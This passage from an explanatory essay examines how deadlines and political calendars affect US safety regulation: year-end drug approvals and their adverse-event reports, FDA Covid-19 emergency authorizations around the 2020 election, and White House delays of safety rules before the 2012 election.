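Cohen and colleagues' explanation, which they call "desk-clearing", is that reviewers treat the end of a month or year as a natural point to finish outstanding work. Lauren Cohen told Nawrat, in *When deadlines turn deadly*, that starting a new year without a backlog has "salient psychological benefits". In support of this, the team found that regulators approved especially many drugs in December when they had approved relatively few earlier in the year.

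Reviewers could equally clear their backlog by refusing applications. The team suggests that they favour approval because outsiders judge an agency by its number of approvals, and because companies and patients protest immediately against a refusal, whereas the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

The appendix has a simple model of the decision. A regulator thinks a drug is safe with probability p. Approving it brings a reward R, minus a larger penalty C if the drug turns out to be unsafe, and refusing it brings nothing. The regulator can also wait one period, at a cost d, and learn the truth. Comparing the three options gives this rule:

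- approve now if p > 1 − d / (C − R)
- refuse now if p < d / R
- otherwise wait.

Suppose R is 1, C is 5 and the loss from waiting is normally 0.2. The regulator then approves a drug at once if its chance of being safe is above 95 percent, refuses it at once if the chance is below 20 percent, and studies it further in between. If an approaching holiday raises the loss from waiting to 0.6, these limits become 85 and 60 percent. The regulator would normally study drugs with a 90 or 50 percent chance of being safe. Before the holiday, it approves the first group at once, although one in ten of those drugs is dangerous, and refuses the second, although half of them are safe.

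The model therefore predicts hasty refusals as well as hasty approvals. Nobody has checked this with the study's data, because regulators generally do not publish the dates of refusals.

The Thanksgiving increase has a more innocent possible explanation. If the office empties on Thursday and Friday, reviewers may sign those two days' worth of approvals earlier in the week. That would put seven days' worth of approvals into five working days, an increase of 40 percent. The measured increase was 0.78 approvals on a normal week of about 1.6, or nearly 50 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from 40 percent. Signing a day or two early need not reduce review time much. But early signing can't explain the December increase, because most approvals moved forward from Christmas week would still fall in December.

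### More reports of adverse events

Cohen and colleagues counted adverse-event reports in the US and EU databases to see whether the rush did harm. In their strictest analysis, they compared each drug only with others that regulators approved for the same disease in the same year. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

| Time of approval | Extra reports, US | Extra reports, EU |
|---|---|---|
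| December | 23% (significant at 10% level only) | 18% (significant at 1% level) |
| The 21st of the month or later | 24% (significant at 1% level) | 8% (significant at 10% level only) |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% (significant at 1% level) | −27% (significant at 10% level only) |

The paper summarises the December effect as about 20 percent. Its US estimate has a 95 percent interval from almost zero to 51 percent. In another US analysis, which adjusts for each drug's sales but compares diseases and years less strictly, the estimate is 41 percent and highly significant. The effect was also larger in busy Decembers. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, drugs approved that month had about 10 percent more reports each.

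These results probably look more certain than they are. The researchers entered a drug once for each disease it treats, so the US analysis has 9,389 rows from at most 3,312 drugs. Their error estimates allow for similarities between drugs for the same disease, but not for the same drug's reports appearing in several rows.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the statistical method. On the same 9,389 rows, a model based on the logarithm of the number of reports gives 28 percent more adverse-effect reports for December drugs, while a Poisson model, a standard method for counts, gives 107 percent more. The logarithmic model treats all drugs alike, but the Poisson model gives more weight to drugs with many reports, so a few of these may account for much of the excess. Press coverage of an early draft cited twice as many adverse effects, which is closer to the Poisson figure.

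The Thanksgiving estimate is implausibly large for a week's difference in timing, and it comes from fewer than a hundred drugs. The appendix uses the week before Lunar New Year as a comparison. FDA staff have no reason to clear their desks for that holiday, yet the drugs they approved that week had about 66 percent more reports of serious events and 67 percent more reports of deaths, both significant at the 5 percent level. The approvals in a single week are therefore probably too few or too varied to support firm conclusions. The results for December and for month-ends are more reliable because they include far more drugs.

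### Hard cases, popular drugs and the timing of applications

The team found no evidence that regulators save their most difficult drugs for December. Drugs approved that month were no more likely to be first in their class or to have molecules unlike earlier ones, in the US or abroad. Reviews that ended in December were not unusually long either. But a drug with a familiar molecule can still be difficult to judge if its trial data are ambiguous. The team also did not adjust for whether a drug had a boxed warning when it reached the market, which the FDA's economists found predicts later trouble.

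A popular drug can have more adverse event reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the number of prescriptions in a national survey, and the December effect did not shrink. They had no prescription figures for Europe, and they could only mark the figures as missing for US drugs that the survey did not cover.

The team also found no sign that companies time their applications so that their riskiest drugs come due during the rush. For US applications after 1998, the team calculated when each drug would have been approved if its review had taken exactly ten months, or six for a priority drug. These dates did not bunch in December, and drugs due then had no more adverse-event reports than others.

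This test is incomplete because companies also rush to submit applications at year-end. The FDA received 17 applications in December 2003 but only eight in December 2004, according to Pink Sheet's *Year-End Rush Of NDA Submissions Missing In 2004, But Approvals Are Up*. Under a ten-month deadline, applications submitted in December are due for a decision in October. Since 2012, however, the standard review of a new active ingredient has taken 12 months from submission, so those decisions are now due in December. The researchers used ten months throughout and did not test whether month-end submissions lead to month-end approvals. Still, these formal deadlines can't explain the surges of the 1980s.

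The other main objection is that reviewers may have settled a drug's safety questions months before the final signature in December. Koblitz (2020) makes this point in *Everyone's a Critic*, a post on an FDA law blog, noting that each drug passes through several layers of approval. Frank Young, the FDA's commissioner in the 1980s, responded similarly to complaints about Merital and Suprol, which the agency approved in December and which later left the market after adverse reactions. "It just surprises me beyond end to call a seven year drug evaluation rushed," he told reporters, according to Pink Sheet.

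A long review can still end with a hastily written label, and a wrong dose or a missing warning can hurt patients even if the drug deserved approval. The study has only dates and later reports, so it can't show how often this happened.

Cohen and colleagues made their data public when *American Economic Review: Insights* published the study in 2021, but no one appears to have independently replicated the study or reanalyzed the data since. The related result about formal deadlines changed when the FDA's economists examined the data, so this result needs the same scrutiny.

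### The estimate of 1,400 deaths

The study also estimates how many people die because of rushed approvals. It assumes that 77 drugs are approved each December in the US and EU, and that a drug approved at another time has an average of 1,200 reports. If December drugs have 20 percent more, that would be 240 extra reports per drug, or about 18,500 in total. In the US data, 7.6 percent of reports concern deaths, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year. At $885,000 a life, a low value taken from government compensation payments, the annual loss would be $1.2 billion. Other assumptions in the appendix raise the estimate to as many as 9,000 deaths and $8 billion.

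The calculation treats the number of reports as a rate of harm, but calculating a rate also requires the number of patients who took the drug, which neither database records. If 1,000 people take one drug and 100,000 take another, 20 reports about the first are far more worrying than 100 about the second. The prescription figures only partly solve this problem.

As in the study by Carpenter and colleagues, a report of a death reflects only a suspicion that the drug caused it. Cohen and colleagues counted only reports in which the drug was the "primary suspect", but many patients who die while taking a new cancer drug die of cancer.

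Even the figure of 77 drugs is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The full sample has about 1,525 December approvals over roughly 35 years, or 43 a year, from all countries, including some in Asia. The figure of 77 may come from a wider set of European records, in which one drug can appear several times. About 14 of the 43 approvals are American, and applying the same assumptions to them gives about 250 reported deaths a year. Keeping the 77 drugs but varying the extra reports across the 95 percent interval of the US estimate gives anywhere from zero to about 3,600 reported deaths a year.

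Koblitz objects that the study leaves out the patients these drugs helped. Cohen and colleagues accept that they cannot measure this benefit, and that faster approval might be an improvement if regulators are generally too cautious. But they doubt that relaxing the standard only before Thanksgiving and Christmas would be the right way to correct this.

### Year-end spending by US agencies

Researchers have found similar bunching in patent offices, courts and government purchasing. The purchasing evidence is especially useful because one department worked under a different rule. Liebman and Mahoney's *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017) found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week earlier in the year. That week accounted for 8.7 percent of the year's spending, according to the American Economic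 Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017).

Liebman and Mahoney then compared official quality ratings of information technology projects. In the 2013 version of their study, year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to score below the middle of the scale. Most agencies lose any money they have not spent by the deadline. The Justice Department, however, could carry over up to 4 percent of its annual budget for technology and related projects (Government Executive, 2014), and its technology spending had neither a year-end spike nor a fall in quality.

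This is better evidence of a deadline's effect than a comparison of December drugs with others, since there was no rush where the rule was weaker. But it comes from only one department, which may have managed its projects better for other reasons. The low ratings may also have a cause other than hasty review, since an agency with money left in September may buy things it wanted less, whereas a drug regulator has to decide on whatever companies submit.

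The remedy for year-end spending would also be hard to apply to drug approvals. Congress can let an agency keep unspent money, but it has no similar rule to relax for drug reviewers, because no law requires them to finish by New Year's Eve.

### A monthly cap or a second look

Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to reduce desk-clearing. The first is a cap, under which a regulator could approve no more than twice its monthly average for the previous 11 months. The FDA tried a voluntary version of this after the rush of December 1987, when Young promised to spread approvals through the year and had managers regularly review the whole list of pending applications. December still accounted for at least half of the new drugs approved in 1988 and 43 percent of those approved in 1989.

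Under a binding cap, the FDA could have approved one new molecular entity in December 1987 instead of 15, because it had approved only six in the first 11 months of the year. The other 14, probably including the antidepressant Prozac, would have had to wait. Because the limit depends on earlier approvals, approving them all would have taken most of 1988. The delay would have mattered little for a few drugs, since Roche and Beecham were caught by surprise and planned to launch their products in the spring anyway.

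Today the same cap would have almost no effect in the US. The FDA approved seven new drugs in December 2024 and seven in December 2025, and the cap would have allowed seven each time. In the study's foreign data, where the surge is larger, it would delay nearly a third of December approvals in an average year. The delays would affect well-reviewed drugs as well as hurried ones, and reviewers who expect the cap could rush approvals in November instead.

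The second proposal is a "holding-tank", in which drugs approved at a month-end, at the end of the year or just before a long holiday would go through one more evaluation, for instance in early January, before they could be sold. Cohen told Nawrat that "a quick review would do wonders". The extra evaluation would target the quality of review more directly than a cap does, and it would delay most of these drugs by only a few weeks.

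A second look would also apply to many drugs. Of the 96 on the FDA's lists for 2024 and 2025, 49 were approved in December or on the 21st or later of another month. Re-examining that many would take a lot of work at an agency that is short of reviewers, and staff might check less carefully the first time if they knew that someone would look again. Limiting the second look to drugs approved in December would reduce the number to 14 in two years. Nawrat also suggests monitoring the drugs more closely after they reach patients, which would not delay approvals but would find a mistake only after people had been exposed to it.

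## Covid-19 emergency authorizations during the 2020 US election campaign

The pressure on the FDA in 2020 came from outside the agency, unlike the pressure behind the year-end rush. The US president openly wanted good news about Covid-19 treatments and vaccines before his party's convention in August and the election on 3 November. The FDA made three important decisions that year under emergency use authorization, which lets it permit an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, during a declared emergency.

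Much of what is known about the pressure on the FDA comes from a 2022 report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The subcommittee's Democratic majority had an interest in making Donald Trump's officials look bad, but the report draws heavily on those officials' own emails and text messages, and on an interview with Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner Trump had appointed.

### A lower standard of evidence

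For full approval, a company needs "substantial evidence" that its drug works, normally from well-controlled trials. The standard for an emergency authorization is much lower. Once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies such authorizations, the FDA can permit a product for a serious or life-threatening disease if it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective". The known and potential benefits must also outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

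The lower standard makes sense when doctors have nothing else to offer. In the earlier example, approving a dangerous product did ten times as much harm as withholding a useful one, so approval was better if the chance of danger was below about 9 percent. If an epidemic makes withholding a useful product five times as harmful, that threshold rises to 33 percent.

The test for an emergency authorization, that a product "may be effective", is vague. A small study without a control group can be enough to meet it, and honest reviewers can easily disagree about whether it does. The law requires no particular kind of trial and no public meeting of experts, so an official who wants to wait can't cite a missing step as the reason. The law also sets no deadline for the review, which leaves room for a politician to set one. The FDA can revoke an authorization quickly, which may make granting one by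 mistake seem less serious.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus. On 19 March 2020 Trump said that it "could be a game changer" against Covid-19. Two days later he called for its immediate use and cited a French study of 36 patients. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, for certain hospital patients on 28 March. The agency relied on small studies that suggested a possible benefit, according to Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022).

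This decision does not seem to have been timed to a political date. The election was seven months away, and hospitals were filling with patients who had a disease with no proven treatment. The president did press for the drug, but he wanted it immediately rather than by a particular date.

On 13 April, Hahn's principal deputy, Amy Abernethy, warned him about a study that had found chloroquine potentially unsafe. The FDA warned the public about heart rhythm problems on 24 April. It revoked the authorization on 15 June, after 11 weeks, because the drugs were unlikely to work and their possible benefits did not outweigh the risks.

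The election became a factor only after that. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, and Steven Hatfill, a doctor who worked for him as a volunteer, tried to get the authorization restored. Hatfill drafted a new request and arranged for the Henry Ford Health System, a hospital group in Detroit, to submit it on 6 July. He told his contact there never to mention Hatfill's link to the White House. In August he proposed to Navarro that the Justice Department investigate the drug's opponents and that Hahn then be asked to restore the authorization. Hatfill predicted that case numbers would start to fall 10 to 14 days after outpatients began treatment, and asked whether that was about the time "some sort of voting goes on".

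This is unusually direct evidence of calendar pressure, but the FDA rejected the request around 10 August. Unlike in March, the agency now had clinical results to set against Navarro's arguments. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that reauthorizing the drug would have made no sense.

### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. It contains antibodies that might help someone who is still ill. The FDA was preparing to authorize it for Covid-19 around the second week of August 2020, but Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other officials doubted that there was enough evidence. The FDA decided to gather more evidence.

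Trump reportedly complained to Collins that his polling was good but "you doctors are killing me". He wanted the authorization by Friday 21 August because the Republican convention opened the following Monday. That Friday, Hahn's chief of staff, Keagan Lenihan, texted the FDA's top lawyer that she would like to be able to tell Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, that it was done. On Saturday, Trump accused the FDA on Twitter of stalling until after the election. Hahn phoned him that afternoon and said the agency had made a decision or was close to one. The FDA issued the authorization on Sunday 23 August.

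The new data had arrived the evening before. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and blood products, told Hahn that seven-day survival was 35 percent better among patients given plasma rich in antibodies than among similar patients whose plasma contained fewer. The patients were under 80, were not on a ventilator, and had received plasma within three days of diagnosis. Because every patient in the comparison had received plasma, the result could not establish how much better plasma was than ordinary care.

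At the White House press conference that Sunday, Hahn misstated this finding, claiming that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with Covid-19. He confused a relative difference with an absolute one. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients die after receiving plasma with few antibodies. A death rate 35 percent lower would be 6.5 in 100, so plasma with more antibodies would save three or four people, not 35. Hahn's claim could be right only if all 100 would otherwise have died. Trump and the health secretary, Alex Azar, made similar claims.

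Hahn apologised publicly the next day, without clearing it with the administration. Trump and Azar never corrected their statements. The health department then told the FDA to cancel its contract with the communications consultant who had advised Hahn to apologise.

The convention clearly affected how officials presented the evidence, but its effect on the decision is harder to judge. The FDA had been ready to authorize plasma two weeks earlier with less data, and Marks had told Hahn on the Friday to expect the new analysis by Sunday, so the agency did not skip the analysis it was waiting for. A few more days would not have been enough for a randomized trial, but without the deadline, Collins and his colleagues might have persuaded the FDA to wait for one.

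An NIH panel said in September that plasma should not be the standard of care, and dozens of hospitals said they would avoid or minimise its use until proper trials were complete. Plasma turned out not to reduce deaths, according to WISH-TV's *Panel*. The main harm was probably indirect, since patients who can get a treatment outside a trial have less reason to join one that might give them a placebo.

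### Two months of follow-up for vaccines

Vaccines are given to millions of healthy people, so a side effect that would be tolerable in a drug for dying patients may be unacceptable in a vaccine. In June 2020 the FDA said it would look for a vaccine that prevented at least half of cases. Over the summer it also decided that, before applying for an emergency authorization, a company should have followed at least half of its trial participants for two months or more after their last dose.

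Hahn said the FDA chose this period after reviewing the literature and its own experience of when harmful effects appear. Krause and Gruber argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that public confidence would depend on the rigour of the criteria, including the length of follow-up. The FDA also wanted at least five severe Covid-19 cases in the placebo group, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). With very few severe cases in a trial, it is hard to tell whether a vaccine prevents them. Another concern was that a vaccine might make the disease worse as immunity faded, which would be easy to miss in early results.

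The two-month follow-up rule gave delayed reactions time to appear but did little to reveal very rare ones. By a standard rule of thumb, if nobody among n vaccinated people has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. About 39,000 people in Pfizer's trial had received their second dose by early November, and roughly half of them had been given the real vaccine. A side effect affecting one person in 10,000 could therefore have gone unseen, however long the follow-up.

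The rule requiring a median of two months of follow-up also made authorization before the election practically impossible. Pfizer expected to reach that median in the third week of November, so the median participant had been followed for only about six weeks on election day. A shorter requirement might have let Pfizer apply before the vote, if the company also had proof that the vaccine worked.

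Trump had told supporters that a vaccine might come "before a special date", and Meadows repeatedly asked Hahn to shorten the timetable. The FDA sent its draft guidance to the health department and the White House in September. Hahn said that Meadows and others objected to the 60 days in the guidance and suggested changes. He said he refused, partly because the press would learn of the changes and the public would trust the vaccine less. On 23 September, Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it.

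Marks sent Hahn the World Health Organization's proposed criteria, which required even more safety data than the FDA's. This is some evidence against Trump's charge that the FDA had chosen its two-month follow-up requirement to hurt him. So is Hahn's account that the agency had informally told manufacturers about the requirement in the summer, while they were still designing their trials.

The FDA found another way to publish the rule. Marks's staff put a summary of the agency's advice to companies in an appendix to briefing papers that the FDA was due to release for a meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. The FDA released the papers on 6 October without approval from the White House, although Hahn had told Meadows they were coming. Later that day Meadows called to say that the formal guidance was cleared. Two administration officials told reporters that nobody had blocked the guidance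 and that it had simply completed its review, GBH reported. The timing of Meadows's call makes that hard to believe. Trump complained the same day that the new rules made it harder to approve vaccines before the election.

### Pfizer's first result

Under the rule, a company could still announce before the election that its vaccine worked. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech had at first expected results in October. Their trial compared the number of Covid-19 cases among vaccinated participants (v) with the number in an equally large placebo group (p), so efficacy was 1 − v/p. An independent committee would review the figures after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases, with a final analysis at 164.

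An early analysis requires a stronger result because a small number of cases can easily split unevenly by chance. At 32 cases, the vaccine had to show 76.9 percent efficacy, according to Science. That corresponds to no more than 6 cases among vaccinated participants and at least 26 among unvaccinated ones, but the committee never made that comparison.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July | Pfizer's large trial begins |
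| 6 October | The FDA publishes the two-month rule |
| 16 October | Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, says the company cannot apply before the third week of November |
| 27 October | Pfizer says that the trial has not reached 32 cases |
| 3 November | Election day; the FDA approves the change that drops the 32-case look |
| 8 November | The committee examines 94 cases |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces efficacy above 90 percent |
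| 20 November | Pfizer applies for authorization |
| 10 December | The FDA's advisers meet in public |
| 11 December | The FDA authorizes the vaccine |

Pfizer (2020) said it had dropped the first interim analysis after discussions with the FDA. Kathrin Jansen, Pfizer's head of vaccine research, told Science that the agency had strongly recommended the change. More cases do give a more precise estimate. With 3 cases in the vaccinated group and 29 in the placebo group, the estimated efficacy would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 67 to 98. With 8 and 86 cases, the estimate would be 91 percent and the interval about 81 to 96.

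Infections in the trial were also rising, from one or two a day to ten or more, so an analysis at 62 cases would come soon after one at 32. Moderna's concurrent vaccine trial had 95 cases at its first analysis, which was planned for 53 (Hofner, 2025). In a fast-growing epidemic, a trial can therefore far exceed its target case count without any political motive.

### Did Pfizer hold the result back?

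Trump claimed on 9 November that Pfizer, the FDA and the Democrats had kept the good news from voters. One part of the record supports his suspicion. While the companies waited for the FDA to approve the new plan, they stored nasal swabs from participants with suspected infections instead of testing them, so those swabs could not produce the 32nd confirmed case. Under the old plan, a 32nd case would have required a report to the FDA, and the companies might have had to publish the result if it was likely to move the share price.

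Pfizer's statement on 27 October that it had fewer than 32 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the trial may already have had unconfirmed infections. Future of Capitalism's *Pfizer Vaccine Timeline* (2020) quotes a report by the health news site STAT that testing resumed the day after the election and that the original plan would probably have produced data in October.

According to Science, the trial reached its 62nd case on 3 November. If five to ten cases were arriving each day, the 32nd probably came between 28 and 31 October. The committee would then have needed time to meet, so an announcement before the election was possible, but only just. An analysis at 32 cases would almost certainly have shown that the vaccine worked, because its final efficacy of about 95 percent implies that only one or two of those cases were in the vaccinated group.

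So the companies did delay learning the result, but their motive is disputed. Compact's *How Pfizer Fixed the Election* argues that the scientific explanation is unconvincing. But by mid-October Pfizer had a good reason to want the larger number of cases, and it could not have applied for authorization any sooner, whatever the first interim analysis showed. Ugur Sahin, BioNTech's chief executive, said that the FDA had never hinted at concern about the election. The companies may also have wanted to stay out of the campaign, which would be a political motive even if they did not want to help either candidate.

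The allegation returned in 2025 with a named source. The House Judiciary Committee (2025), by then under Republican control, said that the drug company GSK had described to it remarks by Philip Dormitzer, a vaccine scientist who had moved to GSK from Pfizer. According to GSK, Dormitzer said in November 2024 that Pfizer's three most senior research executives had been involved in a decision to deliberately slow the testing so that it would not finish before the election. GSK said he was clear that they had slowed the work itself and had not hidden finished results. This would be consistent with the stored swabs, but those had been public knowledge for four years.

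Dormitzer denied the allegation in a letter to the committee, calling it a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025). A Pfizer spokesperson told Reuters reporters Aboulenein and Erman that science had driven the process under the FDA's guidance. The committee subpoenaed Dormitzer's documents and testimony, and federal prosecutors in New York had already opened an inquiry, according to WLS-AM, a Chicago radio station. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a public finding. The allegation still rests on one company's account of a conversation, which Dormitzer says the company misinterpreted.

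The accusation, even if true, concerns the date of an announcement. The vaccine's authorization depended on safety data that were not due until late November. This differs from cases in which officials delayed a safety decision itself until after a vote.

### The authorization in December

The pressure on the FDA continued after Trump lost. Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and Meadows summoned Hahn and Marks to his office the same day. The FDA's advisers met on 10 December, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to authorize the vaccine. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines "NOW". In a phone call, Meadows made an unfinished remark that Hahn thought might refer to his job. The press reported that Meadows had demanded that Hahn resign if the FDA did not authorize the vaccine that day.

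The FDA issued the authorization on the evening of the call threatening dismissal. It had made its decision before the call, so the threat can have changed the timing of the signature by a day or so at most. There is no sign that reviewers dropped any work because of the threat, but it made a sound decision look forced.

### Russia and India

Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, before its large trial had begun. The evidence came from 76 volunteers, enough to check for an immune response and common side effects but not to show whether the vaccine prevented disease. A later trial of about 20,000 people reported an efficacy of around 92 percent. The Russian government wanted to be first and had no vote or anniversary to meet. The vaccine's name recalled the satellite launch of 1957.

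On 2 July 2020, Balram Bhargava, head of the Indian Council of Medical Research, wrote to the hospitals chosen to test Covaxin, a vaccine the council was developing with the company Bharat Biotech. He wanted all the trials completed and the vaccine ready for public use by 15 August, India's Independence Day. The first human trial had not started. The six weeks remaining were shorter than the follow-up period alone that the FDA would soon require, and the trials also needed time to recruit people and give them two doses.

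Indian scientists objected, and the council said it had only meant to cut red tape. No vaccine was available by Independence Day. That target date was easy to discredit because it was absurd. The Indian regulator's later decision had no such date attached, and it authorized Covaxin for restricted use on 3 January 2021 without efficacy results from the large trial. The trial reported efficacy of about 78 percent that summer.

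### The cost of waiting

Covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day in early December 2020, so any delay in authorizing a vaccine meant more deaths. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccination may have prevented more than 4,000 deaths* reports on a single county in Washington State. Sahin had defended the early look at the data by saying that "every day counts".

The two-month rule accounts for only part of the five and a half weeks between the election and the authorization. Pfizer had its first efficacy result on 8 November and applied on 20 November, so the rule delayed the application by at most 12 days. The delay was probably shorter, because the company was still preparing its manufacturing data. If the first efficacy analysis had taken place on 29 October, the wait would have been 22 days. Factories kept making doses in the meantime, so the delay postponed injections rather than preventing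 them.

The calculation also has to include public trust. If everyone in a group would take the vaccine on the day it became available, a 12-day delay would lose about 7 percent of the group's protection over the following six months. Authorizing the vaccine 12 days sooner would lose just as much protection if it led 7 percent of the group to refuse the vaccine for the whole period. For a 22-day delay, the equivalent refusal rate is 12 percent. These figures are based on equal risk every day, so they understate the harm from delay during a winter wave. They also leave out the chance that the extra follow-up would reveal a serious side effect.

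Nobody knows how many people a shorter rule would have discouraged from getting vaccinated, but trust was already fragile. Polls in September 2020 found about half of Americans intended to get a vaccine, down from roughly seven in ten in May. Hahn's fear that a visible change to the guidance would reduce confidence was reasonable, and a wait of up to 12 days was probably worth it. The case for the three-week review that followed is less clear, since Britain reached the same decision nine days earlier.

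### What protected the vaccine decision

The White House pressed for both plasma and a vaccine before a political date, but only the vaccine had a numerical standard in place beforehand. The FDA had to defend a judgement about whether the evidence for plasma was good enough, whereas for the vaccine Meadows had to ask it to shorten "two months", which would visibly weaken the standard. The preface to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) calls the guidance "nonbinding recommendations", but publication gave it force. Manufacturers also had a reason to welcome it, because a clear standard reassured the public about their products. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) describes their support.

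In September 2020, nine companies developing vaccines jointly promised not to apply for authorization until a large trial had demonstrated safety and efficacy. The pledge did not specify two months of follow-up, and any of the companies could have broken it. It mattered because the companies held the trial data. For hydroxychloroquine and plasma, part of the health department could make the request itself, so officials did not need a manufacturer's cooperation. The pledge also discouraged any one company from rushing to apply before the others.

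The FDA had promised to hold a public meeting for any vaccine, where outsiders could question the evidence before the agency acted. The meeting on 10 December came too late to affect the election. Doshi (2020), a critic of the trials, asked whether anyone had analysed hospital admissions and deaths among the severe cases, and whether the data were available for independent checking. The FDA held no such meeting before it authorized hydroxychloroquine or plasma. If outside experts had first discussed the plasma results in public, someone would very likely have caught the mistake about 35 lives in 100 before the commissioner repeated it on television.

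All of this still depended on Hahn and Marks, who published the standard without permission while the president was attacking it. The president can fire the FDA commissioner, and the secretary of Health and Human Services can overrule the agency. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the government should seriously consider making the FDA independent of the department.

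## Safety decisions held back until after an election

The FDA had a safety reason for the two-month follow-up rule that pushed the first Covid-19 vaccine past the 2020 election. In other cases, officials seem to have delayed safety decisions because voters might dislike them. This probably happened to a number of federal rules before the 2012 election, and both sides of the abortion debate say it happened to the FDA's review of the drug mifepristone in 2026. These decisions could have restricted something people were already exposed to, such as a drug or an industrial dust, so waiting prolonged whatever risk it carried. A late drug approval instead keeps a product from people.

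### White House review of new rules

Before an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency publishes a significant safety rule, it must send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House budget office. A Clinton-era executive order gives OIRA 90 days for its review. The order also allows a 30-day extension, which seems to cap the review at 120 days, according to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013). In practice there is no firm limit, because OIRA can ask an agency to request more time. Public Citizen, a consumer group, notes that OIRA faces no consequences for missing the deadline.

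In 2013 Curtis Copeland studied the length of these reviews for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that advises on how government works. The table combines his figures from The Regulatory Review, Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013) and the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*.

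| Period | Average review | Reviews over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2011 | 50 days (no year above 62) | 68 in 2010 |
| 2012 | 79 days | 133 |
| First half of 2013 | 140 days | 93 |

OIRA also finished about 40 percent fewer reviews in 2012 than in 2011. The Washington Examiner's *Obama administration delayed Obamacare, environmental regulations to help Obama's re-election* reports that the total fell from more than 700 to 424. New duties don't explain the drop. President Obama had issued another order on regulation in January 2011, but it left OIRA's responsibilities unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* (2011).

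A review counts toward the average review time only when it ends, so a rule that OIRA holds through an election year does not raise that year's average. Suppose OIRA completes 100 reviews in an election year, each in 50 days, and holds 20 other rules. The average for that year is 50 days. If OIRA completes another 100 50-day reviews the next year and releases the 20 held rules after 400 days each, that year's average is 108 days. Holding rules back in 2012 would therefore explain why the average jumped to its highest level in 2013, after the election, although a continuing slowdown for other reasons would also explain it.

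### What officials told Copeland

Copeland interviewed 14 people at 11 departments and agencies, all anonymously. Several senior employees told him that reviews took longer in 2011 and 2012 because of concern about issuing costly or controversial rules before the election. Their agencies had instructions not to issue such rules unless absolutely necessary, for instance to meet a court deadline, or unless they could show that a rule was uncontroversial. One employee recalled that even some previously uncontroversial rules were delayed for weeks.

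The official review times leave out part of the delay, because OIRA counts only from when an agency submits a rule. The Washington Post reported in December 2013 that some officials had orders to wait up to a year before submitting proposals, so that none would come out before the 2012 election (carried in the Japan Times, *White House delayed rules before election*, 2013). In 2012, only the EPA's administrator and deputy could ask to submit a major rule. The Post quoted a former EPA official as saying that "the word went out the White House was not anxious to review new rules" (Common Dreams, 2013).

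Several of the delayed rules concerned safety or the environment. From November 2011 to July 2013, OIRA held a rule that would have made importers verify the safety of food from foreign suppliers. Other delayed measures included rules on pollution from industrial boilers, a list of "chemicals of concern" and guidance on which waters federal law protects. In Florida, a state both parties hoped to win, the first federal limits on the runoff that feeds toxic algae slipped from March 2012 to January 2013, according to AP's *As the election nears new rules face delays* (2012).

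The proposed limit on workers' exposure to silica, a dust that scars the lungs and causes cancer, spent over two and a half years at OIRA, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Weak Tea and Wide of the Mark*. When the Labor Department published the proposal in August 2013, it estimated that the limit would eventually save nearly 700 lives a year. The review ran 27 months past OIRA's deadline. If it delayed the final rule by the same amount, the delay would cause about 1,600 deaths, most of them decades later. The 2012 election can't explain the whole delay, because about nine months of it came after the election.

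The administration "quietly reopened the regulations pipeline" soon after the election, according to MPR News' *Election over, administration unleashes new rules* (2012). The EPA proposed new water quality guidelines for beaches, and the highway safety agency issued a long-delayed proposal.

The administration denied any political motive. A spokeswoman for the budget office said the office worked as quickly as possible but took the time needed to get complex rules right. Officials also said their approach matched that of earlier administrations, according to CBS News' *W.H. delayed Obamacare, EPA rules till after 2012 election*. The review times don't support that comparison. The average review took no more than 62 days in any year between 1994 and 2011, including 1996 and 2004, when Bill Clinton and George W. Bush were running for re-election.

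Ordinary causes probably also contributed to the delays. Copeland found staffing problems at OIRA and lengthy requests from its reviewers. The office's head, Cass Sunstein, left in August 2012, and the Senate did not confirm a successor until June 2013. In May 2013, six months after the election, 51 rules had still been at OIRA for more than a year, by Public Citizen's count. If the election had been the only reason for holding them, most should have been released by then. The most plausible explanation is that the White House held back contentious rules while OIRA was also slowing down for other reasons.

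### The ozone standard

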